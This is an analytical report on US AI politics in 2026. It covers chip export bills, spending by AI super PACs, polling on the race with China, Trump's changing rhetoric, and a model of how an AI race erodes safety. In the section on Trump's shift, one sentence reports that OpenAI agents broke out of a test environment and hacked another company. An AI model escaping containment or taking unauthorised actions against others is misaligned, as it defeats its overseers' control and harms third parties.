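The lame-duck session is the period of weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Bills that have not passed by the end of it expire. A party about to lose its majority has a last chance to set the terms of those bills, and members who have lost or are retiring no longer need to worry about reelection.

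The defence bill suits this purpose, and Republican leaders chose it for the three chip bills in December 2026. The terms might have been stricter if they had waited, because Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three bills, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

Members of Congress can use the same bill for very different purposes. In late 2025, at Trump's request, House Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on state AI rules to that year's version of the bill (Everett, 2025, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*).

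### Two AI super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The spending and results below come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried shortly after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
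| Best-known funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Both networks serve their funders' interests. Light rules would help the AI companies that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's advocacy arm had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so a law requiring such reports might cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

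#### Why do the win rates say so little?

An invented example shows how a group could win 85% of its races without changing a single vote. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and 8 in close races, each with a 50% chance. If its money has no effect at all, it should expect

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42 wins

which is one more than Leading the Future got. A group that backed 6 safe candidates and 11 underdogs with a 40% chance each would expect about 10 wins out of 17, the same as Public First.

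Leading the Future spent most of its money on likely winners and lost most of its competitive races, according to a WIRED report that Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarises. Both networks stayed out of most general elections, where the national swing to the Democrats was strongest. Leading the Future's allies did spend over $4 million trying to save a Republican senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

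Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate races in Ohio show how much a result can depend on the year. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $40 million to defeat him in 2024, and he lost. He won in 2026 even though a crypto super PAC spent $55 million against him. Brown had also changed his message, from criticizing his 2024 opponent for having sold Chinese-made cars to calling his 2026 opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". The effect of that message is hard to separate from the effect of a bad year for Republicans.

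Candidates who win may not do what their funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules. But a group that wants to block laws needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them. It can also gain by frightening politicians it never targets, an effect that win rates don't measure.

### The race that Alex Bores lost

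Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the fullest account of the campaign money.

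| Source | Amount | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $8 million | Lasher, by attacking Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former New York mayor | At least $10 million | Lasher |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | Over $13 million | Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive | $3.3 million | Bores |
| Dream NYC, funded partly by AI workers | $2.5 million | Bores |
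| Employees of AI companies, giving directly | Over $450,000 | Bores |

AI groups spent more than twice as much to help Bores as to stop him, though he called the donors against him "oligarchs". Including Bloomberg's money, spending totaled about $18 million for Lasher and $19 million for Bores. These totals leave out most of what the candidates raised themselves.

Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from the retiring congressman and New York's governor. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, Lasher's chance of winning was 61% and Bores's was 10% in November 2025, when Leading the Future entered the race. The day before the vote, the figures were 68% and 31%. Both men's odds rose, as they would if the other candidates were fading, so Bores's rise doesn't by itself show that the attacks helped him by making him famous, as some people concluded.

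Bores lost by a small enough margin that $8 million of attacks might have decided the race, but he might have lost by much more without $19 million of support, and one election is not enough evidence to tell which is true.

Leading the Future also lost some support by winning this race. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take direction from either AI camp.

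### What were the advertisements about?

Most of the ads from both networks did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in February, in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*, that Leading the Future had copied this approach from the crypto industry, which had learned to talk about issues voters already cared about. One Leading the Future ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

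In New York, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. One of Palantir's founders donated to Leading the Future.

Public First's network did much the same. The Los Angeles Times found in June that an ad for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump's praise of her. The main exception was the Bores race, where his supporters ran ads about the dangers of AI and the law he had written.

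None of the ads quoted in these articles mentions China, but Leading the Future's spokesmen repeatedly told reporters that the group wanted America to win the race against China. This suggests that its strategists thought the race argument worked better on officials and journalists than on voters.

### What did the exit polls find?

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% would oppose a new data center in their community. Two-thirds said AI would do more harm than good. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats called the issue crucial or major, compared with 39% of Republicans.

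These numbers do not show that AI decided the election. Voters can call many issues a major factor, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centers were not the most important one. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* cites a separate survey in which the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a local data center but still voted Republican.

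The NBC figures also combine AI with data centers, so they cannot separate fear of dangerous AI from worry about electricity bills. They are even less informative about China. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. She may be right, but a voter can object to a nearby data center and still want America to stay ahead of China.

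Local votes could affect the competition with China more directly, because the US needs data centers to keep its large lead in compute. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, including bans in 11 Ohio municipalities, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*. Texas, where OpenAI is building some of its largest sites, elected Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to halt data center construction.

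Politicians may also react to what they think decided an election. Before Ohio's Senator Jon Husted lost to Brown, a Republican campaign memo predicted that if he lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid new data centers.

### What does the Democratic victory change?

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, the Democratic majority will include many of the people who want tougher chip controls and many of those who want tougher AI rules.

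Warren wants both limits on chip sales to China and regulation of technology companies. She signed a letter with four other senior Democrats against the H20 sales in July 2025, and in December 2026 she said that Jensen Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to regulate technology companies (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Her inference is partly weak, because failures to track chips are a good argument for better export enforcement but little evidence about whether AI models need safety tests.

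Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has pressed the Commerce Department over chip controls and has also proposed enforceable AI safety standards, outside audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

The new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Democrats could plausibly find those votes for chip controls, but probably not for broad AI rules that Trump opposes.

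| | What had happened by 5 December 2026 | What people expect in 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Leaders agreed to put three bills in the defence bill | Passage, then arguments over enforcement |
| AI safety rules | House Democrats asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours | Bills on audits and liability, with vetoes likely |
| State AI laws | Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30 | More state laws, and less chance that Congress overrides them |
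| Investigations | Democrats promised inquiries into Nvidia and the administration | Hearings and subpoenas from early 2027 |
| Trade with China | The truce ran to 10 January | Talks in which Trump has less leverage |

Several of these forecasts come from National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, which also warns of possible gridlock. Investigations are the safest prediction because a majority can begin them without Trump's signature. New laws are much less certain because Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

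The investigations could uncover the records behind the H200 and Megaspeed decisions, but lawmakers could also use them to compete over who looks toughest on China. Democrats have a reason to make every chip sale look corrupt, and Republicans who want to distance themselves from Trump may join them.

Trump cannot run again in 2028, but the candidates to succeed him will face the incentives Friedman describes. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, expects AI safety to be a test for politicians in both parties, though his group would benefit if politicians believed that. A candidate could try to look strong by promising to stand up to Beijing, Silicon Valley or both. After 2026, attacking the technology companies may look like the safer choice.

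## What do Americans think about the AI race, and does it matter?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but only a minority would give up safety rules to do so. The federal government spent much of 2025 removing or blocking such rules, citing the need to beat China. Public opinion therefore can't have been the main reason for that policy, though it may have helped change President Trump's language in the autumn of 2026.

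### What do the polls find?

In June 2026, 43% of American adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with people under 30 (56% against 26%).

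In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The 36% are wrong about which country has the best models, but the question did not specify an area of AI, and China is ahead in some areas.

Americans had doubts about their country's position in AI long before DeepSeek became famous. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked half the respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate China's. About 46% of the first group called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% of the second said the same of Chinese research (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019).

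In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that Americans want the United States to develop AI faster than China but also want development to slow down.

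Other pollsters have made people choose. Gallup did so in 2025 with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News did so that December, and the polling company Change Research did so the following April (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). RAND asked only how much US leadership in AI mattered (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

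| Poll | Date and sample | Sponsor | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | Pew | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | 43% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026, adults | AP and NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News and YouGov | September 2026, 2,051 adults | CBS News | Should the US outpace China? Should AI slow down? | Yes to outpacing China, and a preference for slowing down |
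| Change Research, in Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025, adults | Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast, 11% unsure |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
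| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | RAND | How important is US leadership, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |

### Why do people want to lead and slow down at once?

In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even at the cost of speed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of Americans hold both views:

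79 + 80 − 100 = 59

Wanting the United States to lead in AI can be compatible with wanting rules that might slow it down. A country that is ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead, and some people may think that rules make AI better. Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and someone can want that testing and still want the systems to be American.

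People can also rate the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10 without saying what they would sacrifice for it. RAND concluded that the public and the White House agreed, "at least for now", but it had not asked respondents about regulation or any other trade-off. When Gallup did ask, most people were unwilling to accept fewer rules in exchange for faster AI development.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from feelings about China in general. If so, a politician who warns that China will win in AI is mostly drawing on distrust that people already had.

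Competition with other countries is still the AI industry's best argument to the public. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters thought AI did more harm than good to privacy, jobs, the economy and daily life. The exception was America's competitiveness with other countries, which 38% said AI helps and 32% said it hurts.

### How much do wording and sponsors matter?

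How many Americans favor caution depends heavily on the question. In March 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% said strict rules were and 23% were not sure.

Fox News found a much bigger majority for caution three months earlier, and it reported no undecided voters. That explains only part of the difference. If the undecided people are left out of the Napolitan poll, the split is

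43 ÷ (43 + 33) ≈ 57%

to 43%, which is still far from 80 to 20. The rest probably comes from the words. Hardly anyone is against being "careful", but many Americans dislike "strict government regulations". Gallup asked about keeping rules, which sounds milder than imposing them, and its question did not mention China.

The Napolitan question may also have confused respondents. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk (48% to 42%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

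America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, asked people the same question about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, 33%, still a minority, wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14% increase, probably meaning 14 percentage points, up from 19%. The poll had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from people guessing what the pollster wanted to hear.

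Forced choices also make people accept a trade-off they may not believe in. Someone who tells Change Research that they want strict rules "even if" China takes the lead may not expect China to take it, so their answer doesn't mean they would accept losing the race.

Poll sponsors can influence results without dishonesty, because they choose the questions and which answers to publicise. The technology industry association TechNet released its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in November 2025, as Congress considered overriding state AI laws. Of the 1,978 voters surveyed, 75% wanted a single national AI policy and 69% would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race.

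Less than two weeks later, Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, published a poll with a different message. In it, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to stop Republicans from blocking state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

Both results could be accurate. A voter might prefer one national law to fifty state laws, and prefer fifty state laws to none.

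Groups that want to restrain AI have commissioned many of the polls on this subject:

- **The AI Policy Institute**, which favours a more cautious path, put the "better us than China" argument to voters in five different ways in 2023. Majorities rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. A year later, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to being first (TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*).
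- **The Future of Life Institute**, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety (Future of Life Institute (2025)).
- **The Human Artistry Campaign**, a coalition of creative organisations, found that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, points out that AI threatens the jobs of the people it represents.

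Polls whose results do not suit their sponsors are the most useful check on these. Schmidt's group exists because its founders worry about losing to China, yet its own survey found nine people who favoured rules for every one who favoured maximum speed. News organisations and universities have also found wide support for regulation. In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. The preference for caution is therefore real, but 80% is not a fixed measure of it.

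### Do warnings about an arms race change people's minds?

An experiment can show whether an argument persuades people, which comparing polls cannot do because they differ in too many ways at once. The experiment gives randomly chosen groups different messages and asks them all the same questions. Zhang and Dafoe ran one on the AI race in their 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, and they registered their analysis plan in advance.

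Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three messages, which appear in full in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*:

- **Nationalism.** The government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, which compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
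- **War risks.** The two countries might rush to use military AI that they did not fully understand, and cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This gave the same warning about a catastrophe, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could be used for good.

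People were then asked how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | Agreed with investing more | Disagreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
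|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* says that the message lowered agreement "by 27%". The share of people who agreed fell by just three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six, so the 27% figure makes the shift sound larger than it was.

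The 27% refers to an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average. Worked out from the published answers, the control group's score is about 0.614 and the war-risks group's is about 0.446:

(0.614 − 0.446) ÷ 0.614 ≈ 27%

The message therefore moved the average by about 0.17 points on a scale with a four-point range. That is a small effect, and the true effect may be smaller. Testing each of three messages on two statements makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

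The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning about catastrophic accidents, word for word, and had no effect. Perhaps the mention of a world war made the difference, or perhaps people in 2018 listened to Musk more than to Hawking. Musk has since become a much more partisan figure, so his name might have a different effect today.

The nationalist message did not raise support for military spending either. This suggests that the race argument is less persuasive than the people who make it think, although the control group had also read about an arms race, which may already have persuaded some of them.

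Many Americans in 2018 were willing both to arm against China and to cooperate with it. Most people didn't see the two statements as opposites. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other, and 0 would mean no relationship.

#### What newer research adds

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 study, ran an experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical plans for regulating AI whose features varied at random. Respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. In both the United States and China, they preferred to have the government in charge rather than companies. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to reject government authority, and the experiment did not test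 whether talk of a race would change anyone's answer.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. They expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but these people were more supportive. Some may want their own country to have AI because they think it is dangerous. The survey shows only a correlation, but it gives campaigners reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will make them favour a slowdown.

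### Do leaders follow the public, or the public leaders?

Political scientists have good evidence that people take many of their foreign policy opinions from politicians. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people do not have settled opinions and, when asked, answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Those considerations depend on what they have heard from public figures. Attentive citizens tend to move towards a view that leaders of both parties share, but citizens divide along party lines when the parties disagree.

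Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) examined American wars from the Second World War to Iraq and found that the positions of trusted politicians explained support for war better than events such as casualties did.

AI should fit this theory well because, as Jungherr and colleagues note, most people have little direct experience of military technology and rely on mental shortcuts instead. But in experiments published in 2017, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that people take cues from others like them as well as from politicians. AI is also less remote than a foreign war, because hundreds of millions of people use it and many fear for their jobs.

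There is less evidence that the public controls foreign policy. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) compared decades of surveys of officials, business leaders, experts and the public. Officials' views followed those of internationally minded business leaders most closely, and then those of experts. The public had little or no effect. This method could miss some of the public's influence, since officials may never propose a policy they expect voters to hate.

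Scholars call the usual situation a permissive consensus, in which the public has a general preference but lets leaders decide the details. An invented example shows why a large majority may not bind a politician. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 800 want an AI safety law and 200 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, and 10% of the opponents would, then

800 × 0.01 = 8 votes for the law, and 200 × 0.10 = 20 votes against it

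so a politician would lose votes by siding with the four-fifths. Money widens the gap if the opponents also include large donors.

### The test of 2025

According to Abiri, the leaders of both parties agreed in 2025 that America must not lose the AI race or let regulation get in the way. If Zaller's theory is right, the public should have adopted this view too.

Most Americans agreed that leading in AI mattered, but they still wanted rules. In the Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favoured keeping AI safety rules even if that slowed development. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in March 2025 and again in April 2026, after Trump had argued for more than a year that regulation would help China. The two polls were not worded identically, but they show no sign of a large shift towards the president's view.

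Trump may have had more influence on his closest supporters. In a May 2026 poll, his voters who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42% on whether AI should be safe and well regulated even if China then developed it faster. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first, according to *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). Loyal supporters may have followed his lead, or people who already agreed with him may have been more likely to join the movement, and one poll isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

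Policy contradicted public opinion, mostly through orders and plans that Trump could issue without congressional approval. When senators had to vote publicly on the proposed ban on state AI rules, they rejected it almost unanimously.

The majority who favored regulation were easy to ignore, partly because they disagreed about what they wanted. Gallup had not asked which rules they had in mind. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% of voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A senator who opposed any particular bill could plausibly say that most voters had not asked for it.

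The events of 2025 therefore fit the research on the public's weak control over policy better than the research on leaders' power to persuade. Politicians did not need to persuade the public about AI rules, because few voters were going to punish them for failing. The exit polls of November 2026 made it less certain that so few voters would punish them.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's language on AI changed considerably in the weeks around that election. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

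He had political reasons to act. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Even among Republicans, 54% thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). His party was also about to face voters who were angry about data centers.

That poll could not have prompted the task force, because its results came out on 8 October, four days after Trump's announcement. But a CBS News poll conducted in mid-September found similar views, and the White House may well have had its own polling.

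Other events around the same time could have alarmed the public and the president separately, in which case Trump's tone would have come after the polls but not because of them. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. In September, it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

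The companies' change of position probably also made it easier for Trump to accept guardrails. He had long opposed regulation with the support of much of the industry, but once some of its leaders were asking for rules, he could agree without seeming to abandon his allies. If he did listen to executives before voters, that would be consistent with Jacobs and Page's findings.

After the election, Trump partly returned to his old position on AI, though he could have returned to it fully if he had only been trying to win votes. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. But he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, and he did not go back to calling the danger a hoax.

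Trump's actions changed less than his words. By early October, major AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their models, but no binding federal safety standard had followed by early December. Even in his more cautious remarks, Trump made guardrails conditional on the US staying close to or ahead of China, so the race argument still limited what he would accept.

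Public pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the timing and tone of the shift, but a much weaker explanation of the policy itself. Private polling memos or the advice Trump received before 4 October would be better evidence than the order of events.

### Would voters accept an agreement with China?

Public opinion gives a president a lot of freedom to decide whether to cooperate with other countries on AI. When Fox News asked voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored independence (Fox News, 2026).

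In the same month, the polling company Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters a different question on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 77% would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9% would oppose it.

The sponsor wanted a high number, and the question described the agreement before asking about it. But the mention of Trump may explain much of the difference. Republicans who generally dislike international coordination may trust him to get a good deal, which is the kind of influence Zaller and Berinsky describe. If so, these voters might not support the same agreement from a Democratic president.

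Any president would also have to convince people that China would keep its word. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements to limit AI. This distrust is an argument for including inspections in an agreement, but opponents could just as easily use it to argue against any agreement.

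## How much of the rivalry comes from domestic politics, and what risk does that add?

Security concerns probably explain why the United States and China are rivals in AI, and why two very different presidents kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Domestic politics explains much of what has happened within those limits, including which older chips Nvidia may sell to China and how beating China became an argument against AI rules. It is harder to say how much danger this has added, because several routes to harm are plausible but there is little evidence for most of them.

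### Is security or domestic politics driving policy?

One explanation for the rivalry is security. On this view, any American government would compete with China because it is a powerful state with large ambitions in AI, and domestic politics affects only details and timing. The other explanation is that companies, agencies and politicians created much of the race because it was useful to them. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

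| | If security drives policy | If domestic interests drive policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Controls survive a change of president | A new president's allies get new rules | Trump kept the ban on the best chips but dropped Biden's worldwide limits and allowed the H200 |
| Timing | Rules change when China's abilities or conduct change | Rules change around meetings, elections and scandals | The 2022 controls followed security warnings, while most changes since 2025 followed meetings, trade talks or a scandal |
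| Exemptions | They go to the least dangerous goods and buyers | They go to the best-connected companies | Weaker chips got permission first, but their seller also had the president's ear |

The October 2022 export controls are the best evidence for the security explanation. They cost American companies sales, and they came a month before ChatGPT made many voters aware of AI. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces them to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. These officials had no commercial interest in chips, but the foundation now called Coefficient Giving had funded the research group, so even this policy had an indirect link to private money.

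Policy since 2025 fits the security explanation less well. The administration stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within three months, while China's measured lag barely changed. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the resumption angered Washington's national security experts. Hindustan Times gives another example of Trump putting deals ahead of his advisers' concerns. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in June that the arms sales were not up for negotiation, but the package was still unresolved in November.

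Evidence against the security explanation does not always support the domestic one. Trump's liking for deals is more a personal preference than a response to companies or voters, and the pressure on him over rare earths came from Beijing.

Officials also disagreed about what security required. Many of Biden's advisers thought AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance, which was a reason to withhold chips from China. Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he was right, it made more sense to sell American technology as widely as possible. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so his sincere opinion may also have matched his old firm's interests.

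Domestic politics is better at explaining why people describe AI competition as a race. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI, which sells data and AI services, were warning about China and winning large contracts. These companies clearly gained from the warnings, but a government worried only about security might also have requested the money.

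US chip sales to China are a reason not to take the language of an AI race literally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a government that keeps loosening its chip controls is not consistently racing. Trump allowed H200 sales to China, the only serious competitor, in return for a quarter of the revenue, which was a strange decision if he really believed that whoever wins in AI wins everything.

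Security concerns therefore seem to set the limits of policy, and domestic politics decides a lot within them. A president would probably have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China even without any lobbying. The H200 decision and the campaign against state AI laws could more easily have gone the other way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction" fits a race to superintelligence more convincingly than it fits competition in chips or military technology.

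### How can a race make careful people take risks?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everybody.

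Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a competitor's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so the gain is *ε* × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the cost is *ε* ÷ 2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

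*ε* × *s* = *ε* ÷ 2, so *s* = 0.5

The chance of disaster is therefore 50%. Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, but neither can trust the other to do so.

Now suppose both teams can see each other's capability, and one leads by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own to just under 0.2. It would take that risk because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, which here means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to 20%. The average over all possible leads is 67%.

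The race is more dangerous when the teams know more, since the risk was 50% when they knew nothing. The table, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, shows how the chance of disaster changes with the other numbers.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
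| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 (less enmity) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the middle row, learning about the competitor raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Less enmity lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

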